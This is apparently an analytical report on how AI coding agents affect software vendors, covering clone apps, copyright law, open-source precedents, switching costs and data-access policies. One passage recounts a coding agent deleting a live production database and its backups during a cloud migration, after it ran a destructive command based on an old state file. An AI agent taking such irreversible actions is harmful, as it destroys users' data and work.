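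Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, could not import raw files from his camera into LightCraft, a program for developing raw photographs. A few days later, its makers rated it 61 percent ready. Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) praises the speed and small size of ArtCraft's programs but describes rough colour pickers and menus. DesignCraft did not recognise the reviewer's fonts until the reviewer installed an update released minutes earlier. The reviewer could still imagine using it to make a small magazine or to open old files without an Adobe subscription.

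These tests all date from the project's first two weeks, and ArtCraft has kept growing. ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* lists seventeen applications, including new ones for animation, interface design and 3D textures, but still labels them "early alpha" or "in development". ArtCraft's makers evidently find it easier to add a new program than to finish an old one.

Adobe also faced cheap competition before ArtCraft. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* points out that Affinity, which its owner Canva gives away, already does most of what people use Photoshop and Illustrator for. People who still pay Adobe aren't doing so for lack of free features. One likely reason is that colleagues and clients send them Adobe files.

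Adobe does not appear to have replied to ArtCraft publicly. *Adobe MAX 2026 showed me the future of Photoshop, Premiere and Illustrator* (Devo, 2026) reports that Adobe is opening Creative Cloud, its subscription bundle, to AI agents from other companies. This could help Adobe, because an agent that works inside Photoshop needs a subscription and saves its work in Adobe's format. In the long run it could also hurt Adobe, because people who give instructions to an agent have less reason to learn Photoshop's menus and so lose less by switching to another program.

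### What the law protects

A vendor whose code no longer keeps rivals out may sue them. Copyright protects the text of a program and, to some extent, the artwork on its screens. In the United States, it does not cover ideas, systems or methods of operation.

American courts often separate text from function by a method that a federal appeals court set out in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992):

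1. Break the original program into layers, from its overall purpose down to individual lines.
2. Discard whatever efficiency, compatibility or common practice dictated.
3. Compare what remains with the alleged copy.

Copyright may give these products little protection. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court held that the menu commands of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 were a method of operation that Borland could copy. The Supreme Court divided evenly on the case, which left the ruling in place. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code that define how programmers call on the Java platform.

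Copying a product's appearance is legally riskier than copying what it does. In *Tetris Holding v. Xio Interactive* (2012), a federal court found that a Tetris clone infringed copyright. Xio could use the game's rules, but it had also copied the look of the pieces and the board. Clones that reproduce a vendor's icons or artwork run the same risk, though a vendor has a much weaker claim over plain menus and toolbars.

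Copyright also does not forbid two people from independently writing similar code. Clean-room rewriting is a way to prove that code was written independently. One team studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to reproduce the built-in software of IBM's personal computer, which let other manufacturers sell compatible machines.

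Using an AI model makes it harder to prove that code was written independently, because the model may have read the original code in training. Adobe keeps the code of current Photoshop versions secret, so a model is unlikely to have learned it. Thomas says he copied nothing copyrighted, according to Creative Bloq. Malo and colleagues treat "clean-room" as the makers' description, which the public record does not confirm.

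The problem is much harder to avoid for open-source software. In 2026 the developer Dan Blanchard used Claude Code to rewrite chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. The old version's licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to share the changes on the same terms. Blanchard released the rewrite under the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in closed products. The library's original author objected that Blanchard could not claim a clean room because he had maintained the old code for years. Futurism's *Clean Room as a Service* recounts the heated debate that followed. Malus, a satirical website, offered companies AI rewrites of open-source packages that would free them from the licence terms. Blanchard said he was not sure at first that it was satire, since someone would probably build the real thing.

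AI can also weaken a vendor's copyright in its own code. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make someone the author of what an AI system produces, and in March a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. People can still own the parts they write, select or arrange. But a vendor whose agents write most of its product may find it hard to prove that it owns a passage that somebody copied word for word.

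Patents can protect more than copyright because they can cover what a program does. Developing a program independently, even in a clean room, is no defence against a patent claim, and customers who use an infringing program can also be liable. But a patent covers a specific invention and usually expires 20 years after the application, so anyone may copy the basic functions of long-established programs. Software patents have also been harder to defend in the United States since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable.

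Contracts may protect a vendor better than copyright does. Terms of use often forbid customers to take a program apart or to use it to build a competitor. SAS Institute, an American maker of statistical software, sued World Programming, a British firm whose program could run customers' existing SAS scripts, for copyright infringement and breach of licence. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2012 that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, and that a licensed user may study how the program behaves even if the contract forbids it. SAS's copyright claim also failed in the United States, but an American appeals court upheld a finding that World Programming had broken its licence and obtained it by fraud, and SAS was awarded about $79 million.

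A firm that bought one subscription and had an agent study the product would be in a similar position to World Programming. The subscription terms are harder to enforce against customers who build a tool only for their own use, because the vendor can rarely see it. The terms also do not bind people who never accepted them, including someone who works from public videos and manuals.

### What buyers have done so far

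The clearest evidence that customers are building software instead of buying it comes from a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it make its own version. Malo and colleagues, who report the result, note that the survey did not measure how much money was involved or whether the tools worked. If each of those organisations had dropped one of a hundred equally expensive products, total spending would have fallen by only about 0.3 percent.

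Programmers mostly report building software for reasons other than replacing a paid vendor. Of 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey who build software in-house, 77.3 percent said they write small scripts, 63.0 percent make internal tools for their team, and 18.6 percent are replacing a paid vendor. Respondents are developers who chose to take part, so they do not represent the people who approve software purchases.

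US national accounts show no shift from buying software to writing it in-house. Packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of private software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The largest drop, from 39.7 to 37.1 percent, was in custom software written for particular clients by outside contractors, whose main product is code.

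These figures could understate how much software firms build themselves. Statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so if the same staff produce twice as much with AI agents, measured investment stays the same. Higher subscription prices also raise packaged software's share even if customers buy no more of it. The series ends in 2025, before the models used to build ArtCraft came out.

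Open-source substitutes for narrow software products have multiplied. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and searched for open-source projects that do the same core job. They found 575, a third of them created after February 2025, though their automated screening probably let in some poor matches. All six candidates to replace the screen recorder Screen Studio were created after that month, as were four of the five for Smallpdf, a set of PDF tools. QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, gained no new candidates. People may ask a general AI assistant to paraphrase instead, so a product could lose its customers even if no one writes a replacement.

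Customers can leave quickly once they have an alternative. Programmers posted about 113,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by more than a third between 2017 and 2022, so AI does not explain the whole decline. The site is also easier to abandon than most paid software, because asking a question there is free and leaves nothing to migrate.

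Malo and colleagues suggest two checks on their own warning. By 2028, surveys should show whether the share of in-house builders replacing a vendor has risen above 18.6 percent. By 2031, the vendors most exposed to in-house building should be losing seats or cutting prices relative to less exposed ones. Malo and colleagues would consider the strong form of the warning wrong if agents keep improving and direct measures of replacement stay flat.

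## What free open-source software did to incumbents

Vendors had to compete with free products long before coding agents existed. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its code. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991. By the early 2000s more than 3,000 developers in 90 countries had contributed to it, and companies could download it for free instead of paying Microsoft for Windows. Free software displaced paid products in some markets and had little effect on them in others.

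### Where free software won

Free software won most clearly on servers, the computers that supply websites and company networks. A web server is the program that sends a page to a visitor's browser. Browsers and web servers communicate through a public standard, so a site's owner can replace the program without visitors noticing. The people who choose web servers are mostly programmers, who can install and repair a free one. Microsoft's web server, IIS, ran 3.3 percent of websites in May 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of web servers* (2026). Netcraft's *November 2025 Web Server Survey* (2025) counts computers instead of sites and puts Microsoft at 7.1 percent, against 42.1 percent for nginx and 21.3 percent for Apache, which are both open source.

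The fastest-growing web server belongs to Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks. The December 2025 figures come from W3Techs' *Usage of web servers broken down by ranking* (2025), and the later ones from W3Techs (2026).

| Web server | All sites, December 2025 | Top 1,000 sites, December 2025 | All sites, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.4% |
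| Cloudflare | 25.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% |
| Apache | 24.5% | 9.7% | 22.7% |

Busy sites pay Cloudflare for its worldwide network of data centres, and its web server comes with the service. Web server code had become free, so customers paid for the network.

Linux also displaced paid operating systems on servers, at first mostly those of companies other than Microsoft. In early 2003 Sun's customers seemed to be moving to Linux fastest. Sun sold its own hardware with its own version of Unix, and because Linux closely resembles Unix, its customers' programs and skills carried over.

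### Where paid software held on

Oracle and Microsoft sell databases, PostgreSQL and MySQL (which Oracle has owned since 2010) are free, and all four have been among the most widely used for decades. A company starting a new application can easily choose a free database. But a bank that has run on Oracle for twenty years has thousands of small programs written in Oracle's own dialect, and must convert and test them all before it can switch. Free databases therefore won much of the new business, while the paid ones kept their old customers.

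On desktop computers, Microsoft kept its lead over free software. Windows still runs on well over half of them and Linux on only a few percent. Most people wanted programs that existed only for Windows, and manufacturers sold computers with Windows already installed. Free office suites have been available since the early 2000s, yet Microsoft 365 has more than 400 million paid business seats. Free suites open Word and Excel files but sometimes change the layout, which matters to anyone who regularly exchanges documents with clients. Munich's city government finished moving about 15,000 computers to Linux and free office software in 2013, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

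Android runs roughly 70 percent of the world's smartphones. Its core is open source, so any manufacturer may copy that code. Google keeps control through its Play app store, its own apps, and background services that other companies' apps use for notifications and maps, which manufacturers need a licence from Google to include. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring manufacturers that wanted the Play Store to install its search app and browser, and for barring them from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. A court later cut the fine to about €4.1 billion.

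Huawei's experience comes close to the free-copy test. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, then one of the largest phone makers. Huawei kept the open Android code but lost Google's apps on new models. Its sales collapsed abroad but at first grew in China, where phones do without Google's apps anyway. Later restrictions on chips hurt Huawei everywhere.

### A model of Linux against Windows

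In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003) asked whether a paid product can survive against a free one that improves as people use it. A mixed duopoly is a market with two suppliers, only one of which seeks profit.

1. New customers arrive all the time, and each chooses Windows or Linux.
2. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. If b is Windows' lead in quality, a customer at position x, between 0 and 1, will pay up to b(1 − x) extra for Windows. At a price of p, Windows therefore wins a share q = 1 − p/b of the newcomers.
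3. Each system improves with use, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. The lead b rises with y, which is the number of past Windows users minus s times the number of past Linux users. If s is above 1, each Linux user counts for more, which is plausible because Linux users can repair the code themselves.
4. Microsoft sets its price to earn the most over time, knowing that a customer won today makes Windows more attractive tomorrow.

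To keep its lead y steady, Windows must win s customers for each one that Linux wins. Its share of new customers then settles at s/(1 + s) and its price at b/(1 + s). The lead settles at the level where a one-unit rise in y would increase b by a proportion r(s − 1)/s, where r is Microsoft's discount rate.

In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's example, Linux could eventually become 50 percent better than Windows, r is 5 percent, and s is 1.8. The other rows use the same formulas with higher values of s.

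| Case | Windows' share of new customers | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free rival | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| s = 1.8 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| s = 3 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| s = 9 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The more Linux improves through use, the more customers Microsoft must win for Windows and the less it can charge. A monopolist would sell to half of new users and leave the rest without an operating system, while Microsoft, facing competition from Linux, sells to almost all of them at a low price. Market share is therefore a poor guide to market power when a rival product is free.

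Windows survives in this model however good Linux could become, on four conditions:

- **Windows starts ahead.** If customers already think Linux at least as good, nobody pays for Windows. This may explain web servers, where Apache became popular before Microsoft had a strong product.
- **Microsoft prices for the future.** The price that earns most today wins only half the newcomers. If s is above 1, the lead then shrinks until nobody will pay.
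- **An extra copy costs little to supply.** In the example, Windows can never hold its lead at a price above 2/(1 + s). If s is 3 and each customer costs more than 0.50 to serve, Microsoft cannot profitably keep its lead.
- **Few would-be buyers have committed themselves to Linux.** If a share of at least 1/(1 + s) refuses Windows at any price, even giving it away will not hold the lead. With s at 3, that share is a quarter.

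The condition on costs matters more now that some vendors pay for AI computing each time a customer uses their software. These vendors are less able to match a free rival's price, particularly when the rival's users pay for their own AI.

Microsoft behaved much as the model predicts. In 2002 a sales executive e-mailed managers that they could draw on a special fund to offer large institutions steep discounts, or free software if necessary. "Under NO circumstances lose against Linux," the executive wrote. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also classified the policies of about thirty governments and found 13 that favoured Linux, five that favoured Microsoft and 12 that had made commitments to both.

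Illegal copying can help the incumbent too, because people who copy Windows for free have less reason to try Linux. Across 51 countries, Linux's share was lower where software piracy was more common (correlation −0.43). But richer countries had both less piracy and more Linux, so income may explain part of the correlation.

The model leaves out features of real markets that could favour either side. In the model, customers never switch after their first choice, and there is no third supplier. Both systems improve only through use, so Microsoft cannot spend its profits on improving Windows.

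### Effects on sales and prices

Most research on competition between free and paid software is theoretical. The studies of it listed in *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (2026) are analytical models, and in one of them an open-source firm can earn more than its proprietary rival.

*Dynamics of Consumer Demand for Proprietary Software* uses data on about 100,000 paid and 130,000 open-source programs from 1995 to 2010. In preliminary results, the entry of open-source software reduced demand for paid multimedia and security programs but not for office suites or communication software. The study suggests that paid products might escape harm because switching costs are too high, because the free program attracts people who would never have paid, or because it introduces people to a product they later buy.

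The pattern fits the free-copy test. A media player stores little that its user would miss, while office files pass between colleagues.

Free competitors can also lower an incumbent's prices even if they win no customers. *What to share, when, and where* (2022) describes an organisation that found a supplier's infrastructure software too expensive. It built a replacement for its own use, then released the code, partly to gain an advantage in negotiations with the supplier. Agents make this tactic available to customers that previously could not afford to build a replacement.

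Some incumbents respond by improving their products. *The Impact of Entry and Competition by Open Source Software* found that open-source entry increased innovation in the software industry. This would fit Sutton's theory that firms compete by spending more on quality. However, the study predates coding agents.

Recent installation data show both outcomes. Malo and colleagues collected the data from Homebrew, a program installer popular with programmers on Apple computers.

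| Program | What it does | Earlier yearly installs | Yearly installs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postman (paid plans) | Tests connections between programs | 63,350 (2019) | 139,258 |
| Bruno (open source) | The same | Almost none | 75,820 |
| Notion (paid plans) | Shared notes and documents | 6,140 (2019) | 60,782 |
| AppFlowy (open source) | The same | Not reported | About 1,460 |

Among Homebrew users who share their data, Bruno reached 54 percent of Postman's installs, and AppFlowy reached 2.4 percent of Notion's. The difference probably has to do with who uses the products and what they store. Bruno's users are programmers, and it saves their work as ordinary files on their own computers. Notion holds a whole team's documents, so one person can rarely leave alone. Postman also grew, so Bruno may have attracted people who would otherwise have used something else or nothing. These figures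 also don't measure paying customers. Bruno predates ChatGPT, so its success is not evidence of what agents can do.

### What free code is worth

Because free software has no price from which to calculate its value, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated what it would cost to replace. They used a survey of the open-source code inside companies' products and a database of the code behind websites. They converted lines of code into hours of work and priced the hours at programmers' wages around the world, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarises in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*.

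Rewriting every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The Decoder's *Study* reports that about 3,000 developers, 5 percent of the total, created 96 percent of the $8.8 trillion in value. The data leave out operating systems, including Linux.

The $8.8 trillion estimate depends heavily on the unlikely assumption that, if open source vanished, each company would write its own replacements. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies would buy most of them from new vendors. An appendix to the Harvard paper estimates only $177 million for this case, in which one firm rebuilds each package and sells it. Even estimates of the cost to companies range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, according to the Linux Foundation's *The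 Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*.

Both main figures measure labour saved, not how useful the software is. If agents cut the labour of writing code by 90 percent, the same method would give $880 billion instead of $8.8 trillion, even though companies would use the same programs. Counting lines of code also ignores maintenance and non-technical work, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) points out, and it is less clear that agents have reduced that work so far.

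### Who earned the money

Companies earned money from open source by selling related products and services. Red Hat gave away its version of Linux and sold subscriptions, support and training. In fiscal 2009 these brought in $652 million, while the company spent $130 million on research and development. IBM, which bought Red Hat in 2019 for about $34 billion, had long contributed to Linux because it sold programs that ran on it, as well as consulting.

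*Industry Equilibrium with Open Source and Proprietary Firms* (Llanes and de Elejalde, 2009) models how firms choose between sharing their code and keeping it secret. Each firm sells software with a complementary product, such as support. Sharing cuts development costs but lets rivals use the improvements. If customers care mostly about the complementary product, every firm shares its code. If they care mostly about the software, a few large firms keep theirs secret and many small ones share. Cheap code could therefore lead more companies to share their code, if it gives customers less reason to prefer one firm's software to another's.

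Free software also created demand for paid products. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that free web servers helped build the commercial internet, which needed paid databases and cloud computing. The paper uses open source as a precedent for freely downloadable AI models.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, did especially well. Amazon could take a free database program, run it on its own machines and charge customers by the hour. Customers paid to avoid installing, repairing and backing up the program themselves, and most already had an Amazon account. Amazon did not have to pay the company that had written most of the code.

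Several of these companies changed their licences to stop this. In each case, others kept developing the last open version as a separate project, called a fork.

| Program | Change of licence | Fork | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine (Elastic) | 2021: limits on selling it as a service | OpenSearch, begun by Amazon | Elastic added an open-source licence in 2024 |
| Terraform, which sets up cloud systems (HashiCorp) | 2023: no use in competing products | OpenTofu, begun by smaller rivals | IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in 2025 |
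| Redis, a fast data store (Redis) | 2024: limits on selling it as a service | Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle | Redis added an open-source licence in 2025 |

A new licence covers only new versions, so the companies could not restrict the versions they had already released. Relicensing could still slow a rival that lacked the engineers to maintain a fork, but Amazon had plenty of engineers. Amazon then priced its hosted version of Valkey, a Redis fork, 20 to 33 percent below its hosted Redis, so customers received part of the gain.

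The companies that wrote the code did not necessarily fail. Elastic's annual revenue grew from $608 million in fiscal 2021 to about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2025, while Amazon was selling a fork of its code. Elastic had its own hosted service, sales staff and large customers. Teece's argument that easy copying benefits the owners of complementary assets explains both Amazon's success and Elastic's survival.

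### AI and the people who maintain open source

AI agents build programs largely out of open-source packages, so their output depends on the people who maintain those packages. Many maintainers earn little directly, but they benefit when users read their documentation, report faults, hire them or buy an extra product. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI reduces these benefits, because an agent can choose and install a package without the user learning its name.

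Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. People used to discover Tailwind's paid products while reading the documentation.

In the model of Koren and colleagues, developers pay to build a package, learn how good it is, and release it if the expected reward covers the cost of sharing and upkeep. AI lowers the cost of building, but it also lowers the reward, because only direct users reward developers and AI reduces direct use. New packages are built from existing ones, so a rise or fall in the supply of packages leads to further change in the same direction.

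Suppose 70 percent of use goes through AI. With the central values that Koren and colleagues choose, their formulas give the following changes.

| Outcome | Only developers use AI | Users go through AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The cost saving is too small to make up for the lost reward. Development becomes about 12 percent cheaper, so the reward per user could fall by about 11 percent without reducing the number of developers who start packages, but it falls by 70 percent. To prevent the decline, people who use packages through AI would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much as direct users do, or 84 percent of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the package, such as grants. Koren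 and colleagues propose that AI suppliers share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages their agents load, much as music services pay artists.

These results depend on the strong assumption that nearly all the reward for open source comes from direct users. But Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly through their employees' work. Llanes and de Elejalde report that 73.5 percent of developers of Linux for embedded devices worked for commercial firms. Companies that need Linux will probably keep funding its development, so the danger is greater for small packages whose users don't know they depend on them. The model also assumes that people remain essential to development. If AI agents could maintain packages well, upkeep would be cheaper and maintainers would need less reward.

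So far agents have also added to maintainers' work. *Vibe Coding* (2026) links the model to curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose lead developer stopped paying rewards for finding security flaws. He had reported that about 20 percent of the security reports in 2025 were worthless AI output, which volunteers spent hours checking.

### Where the precedent fails

Open source relied on volunteers, who mostly built what they wanted themselves. Programmers wrote excellent web servers and programming tools, but few volunteered to write payroll software for dentists. AI agents will work on anything that someone pays for. ArtCraft's office and design programs are unfinished, but its makers produced the first versions in days, while volunteers had needed years in the same categories.

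Free software also needed skilled users. Kuan, cited by Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, concluded that open source would suit programmers' tools better than word processors, because programmers can adapt the code to their needs. Malo and colleagues similarly call open source a "partial precedent" because somebody has to choose the program, adapt it, check it and keep it running. If agents take over much of this work, free software could spread to offices that would never have installed it. It will still have trouble where a customer's colleagues, files or apps are tied to the incumbent.

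Open source had an advantage that agent-built software lacks. Thousands of people tested and repaired the same version of Linux, so each user's discovery helped the others, whereas a company that builds a private tool has to find its faults alone. Newer public alternatives may also have few contributors. In a small sample that Malo and colleagues examined, open-source alternatives to commercial products created since ChatGPT had a median of 4 contributors, against 167 for older ones, though the older projects had had more time to recruit. Unless agents can find and repair faults without many users to report them, separately built programs may never become as reliable as a shared one.

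Incumbents also had years to respond to Linux. Torvalds released the first version in 1991, Microsoft employees were discussing how to defend against it by 1998, and the discount fund came in 2002. A vendor of a simple product may have only months before a rival built by AI agents appears, which leaves less time to cut prices, improve the product or find something else to sell.

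## Switching costs and data

People use the phrase "data advantage" for two different things. One is the customer's own records, such as ten years of invoices, stored in a vendor's system of record (the software that holds an organisation's authoritative data). The customer owns these records, but the work of moving them ties the customer to the vendor. The other is data the vendor owns, such as a credit bureau's files on millions of borrowers, which makes its product better than a newcomer's. Coding agents can do much of the work of moving a customer's records, but they cannot recreate a credit bureau's data on who paid their bills.

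### How lock-in sets prices

A customer faces a switching cost when they have invested in dealing with one seller and would have to repeat the investment with another, as Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. Learning a program's menus is one such investment. Once customers have made it, their seller can charge them more than rivals would. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete hard for new customers with low introductory prices. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

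Suppose a company needs a program for six years and buys it in two three-year contracts. Any vendor can supply it for $80,000 a year, and changing vendors halfway would cost the company $150,000.

- **Second contract.** A rival that sells at cost asks $240,000 for the three years. The company would also have to pay $150,000 to switch, so its current vendor can charge up to $390,000, or $130,000 a year.
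- **First contract.** Every vendor knows that the winner will earn an extra $150,000 later. Competition therefore pushes the first price down by that amount to $90,000, or $30,000 a year.

The company pays $480,000 in total, the same as if switching were free. In this simplest case, lock-in changes when customers pay but not how much. Klemperer argues that customers usually fare worse than this, because vendors focus on their own captive customers instead of competing for one another's, and buyers who worry about future prices respond less to a discount today. Most theoretical models predict that switching costs raise profits, and the limited laboratory evidence supports this, but Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets. In simulations based on grocery purchases, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) found that prices fell as switching costs rose, though switching margarine brands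 is much easier than switching payroll systems.

In this example, cheaper switching benefits customers who are already locked in, at the expense of the vendors who won them with discounts. If the switching cost fell to zero after three years, the company would save $150,000 on its second contract, having already received a discount on its first. New customers would pay $80,000 a year from the start, with no introductory discount.

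A vendor that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. The more old customers it has, the higher the price it prefers, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. This leaves room for an entrant that sells only to new customers, much as free databases won new applications while Oracle kept its old customers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) concludes that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry but discourage sellers from competing for one another's existing customers. Lower switching costs would make that competition worthwhile.

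### What a switch costs

*Up the Stack*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapur on how AI companies might lock in their customers, describes how documents, workflows and customisations build up around enterprise software until replacing it resembles "open-heart surgery". The $150,000 in the example might consist of four parts. The figures are invented, including the assumption that agents remove 80 percent of the first two.

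| Part of the cost | Without agents | With agents | With agents and twice the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | $40,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilding integrations | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Retraining staff | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost of failure | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$78,000** | **$108,000** |
| Highest yearly price at renewal | $130,000 | $106,000 | $116,000 |

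Besides converting records, agents can quickly write new connections to other systems if somebody knows what the old ones did. Customers of SAP, a German company whose software runs accounting, purchasing and payroll for many large firms, often lack that knowledge. SAPinsider reports a 2025 survey on moving to SAP's newer cloud product, in which 62 percent of organisations named high project cost as a key barrier and 55 percent named duration. In the same survey, 43 percent said their systems were too complex to move to one version of the product, often because of custom code and undocumented exceptions. An agent can read the code, but the exceptions may be known only to employees who have since left.

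Agents do less to reduce the cost of retraining, unless staff can tell an agent what they want instead of learning the new menus. The expected cost of failure in the table is based on a 1 percent chance of losing $3 million through missed orders or late wages. Agents can lower that chance by testing more thoroughly or raise it by making mistakes.

### AI-assisted migrations

In the best-documented change of vendor, SaaStr, which publishes advice for software companies, moved more than ten years of marketing data from Marketo to Salesforce Marketing Cloud. An agent did most of the work in about an hour, for roughly $14. The move still took a week because Marketo limited how much data could pass through its API. One employee also spent two full weeks on the project, and that time probably cost a few hundred times as much as the agent. SaaStr thinks a company can change only about one core vendor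 a year. Its staff had dreaded losing a program they had used for a decade, but a week after the change its founder did not want to go back.

Marketo had raised its price five years in a row and asked for another 12 percent. SaaStr says it would have stayed for $20,000 if Marketo had relaxed the limits that stopped SaaStr's agents from analysing SaaStr's own data. SaaStr invests in start-ups that sell AI agents, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it is frank about the work involved.

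PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* relays reports in The Information that five companies with 20 to 70 staff dropped Salesforce or its competitor HubSpot within six months, replaced it with software they built with AI, and cut their software costs by 40 to 80 percent.

| Company | What it replaced | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management, property investment, about 55 staff | Salesforce, then two property programs | Saves about $100,000 a year; upkeep costs about $300 a month |
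| Atonom, a start-up, 45 staff | A $40,000 Salesforce contract | Expects to pay $1,200 a year |
| Seattle Seawolves, a rugby club, 70 staff | Salesforce and its ticketing system | Took four months; saves about $100,000 |

These companies used little of what they paid for. Atonom's chief revenue officer said nobody there used Salesforce to its full potential. The savings also leave out staff time, and firms whose projects went badly are less likely to talk to reporters. Among large companies, the drugmaker Sanofi is moving 80 percent of its use of ServiceNow, a system for handling internal requests, to AI agents, and hopes to save at least $10 million a year. ServiceNow still reported a 97 percent renewal rate for the first quarter of 2026, but that rate would not reflect any discounts customers won by threatening to leave.

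Time savings seem to shrink as projects get bigger. The Decoder reports that Salesforce moved one of its own APIs in 13 days instead of an estimated 231, a 94 percent reduction. That project involved no new vendor and no retraining of customers' staff. SAP (2026) set a target of at least 35 percent less effort for assistants that help customers move from its older system to its own cloud. E3 Magazine describes an SAP rollout that automated about 60 percent of test cases and finished about 10 percent faster than comparable projects. The three figures measure different things, but the gains shrink in much the same way as they do between writing code and releasing software.

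Agents can also cause the failures that customers fear. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, had Claude Code move a website to Amazon's cloud, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on alexeyondata. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the site in the same setup as his course platform, although the agent advised against it. The file that recorded which machines already existed was on his old computer, so the agent began to create duplicates. Grigorev then gave it an archive containing the old file, and the agent loaded that file and ran a command to delete everything listed in it. This deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon recovered a copy after about 24 hours. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands unchecked.

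Larger failures happened before agents did any migration work. Birmingham City Council replaced SAP with Oracle in 2022, with an original budget of about £20 million. The new system could not produce reliable accounts, and the estimated cost passed £100 million. A finance director who remembers this may decline a cheap migration even if the agent's demonstration goes perfectly.

### Control of the exits

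An agent can move only the data it can reach, and vendors control most of the access. SAP (2026) published a policy in April that limits customers to documented uses of its APIs. Large-scale extraction and autonomous AI agents must go through an architecture that SAP endorses, and SAP can set quotas on data exports. It is also closing ODP-RFC, an interface that some customers used to copy data into other companies' products. Affected customers can postpone the closure until the end of 2026.

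SAP says it needs the policy for security and stability, because AI agents send far more requests than its systems were built to handle. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* quotes SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, saying that the company has to throttle interfaces that receive millions of calls. The problem is real, but DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, suspects that the restrictions go beyond what is technically necessary. DSAG also complains in *New SAP API Policy* (2026) that customers don't know which rules are part of their contracts or whether SAP will charge for access.

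Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* argues that outside agents, such as Microsoft's, can reach SAP data only through SAP's own agents, which meter the traffic. SAP replies that customers may use any AI platform that connects through its endorsed routes. Its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, promised "full interoperability" in October, as Tredger (2026) reports in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*. Both accounts can be true, because customers can choose the agent while SAP sets the route, speed and perhaps price of its access.

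SAP offers agents to customers who are moving to its own cloud, but limits what agents can do to help customers move to a competitor. This difference matters most now because SAP plans to end standard support for its older system after 2027, and customers who have to pay for a migration anyway lose less than usual by switching to a rival.

PYMNTS reports that ServiceNow and Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, have also introduced metered access for outside agents. Salesforce restricted bulk copying of messages from Slack, its workplace chat service, in 2025, but in 2026 it had an agent enter suppliers into SAP during a conference demonstration. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Salesforce said the agent had not called any protected API because it used SAP's ordinary screens, and that experts disagreed about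 whether this broke the policy. An agent that can fill in a form can also copy what is on the screen. Extracting ten years of records this way is slow, and a contract can forbid it, but it makes it harder for vendors to block data extraction completely.

Some vendors have charged for the exit itself. Amazon's list prices for moving 100 terabytes out of its cloud came to roughly $8,000. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped such fees in 2024 for customers who were leaving for good, shortly after the European Union adopted its Data Act. The main switching rules of that law have applied to cloud services, including software that customers use online, since September 12, 2025:

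- Customers can leave with no more than two months' notice.
- The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible.
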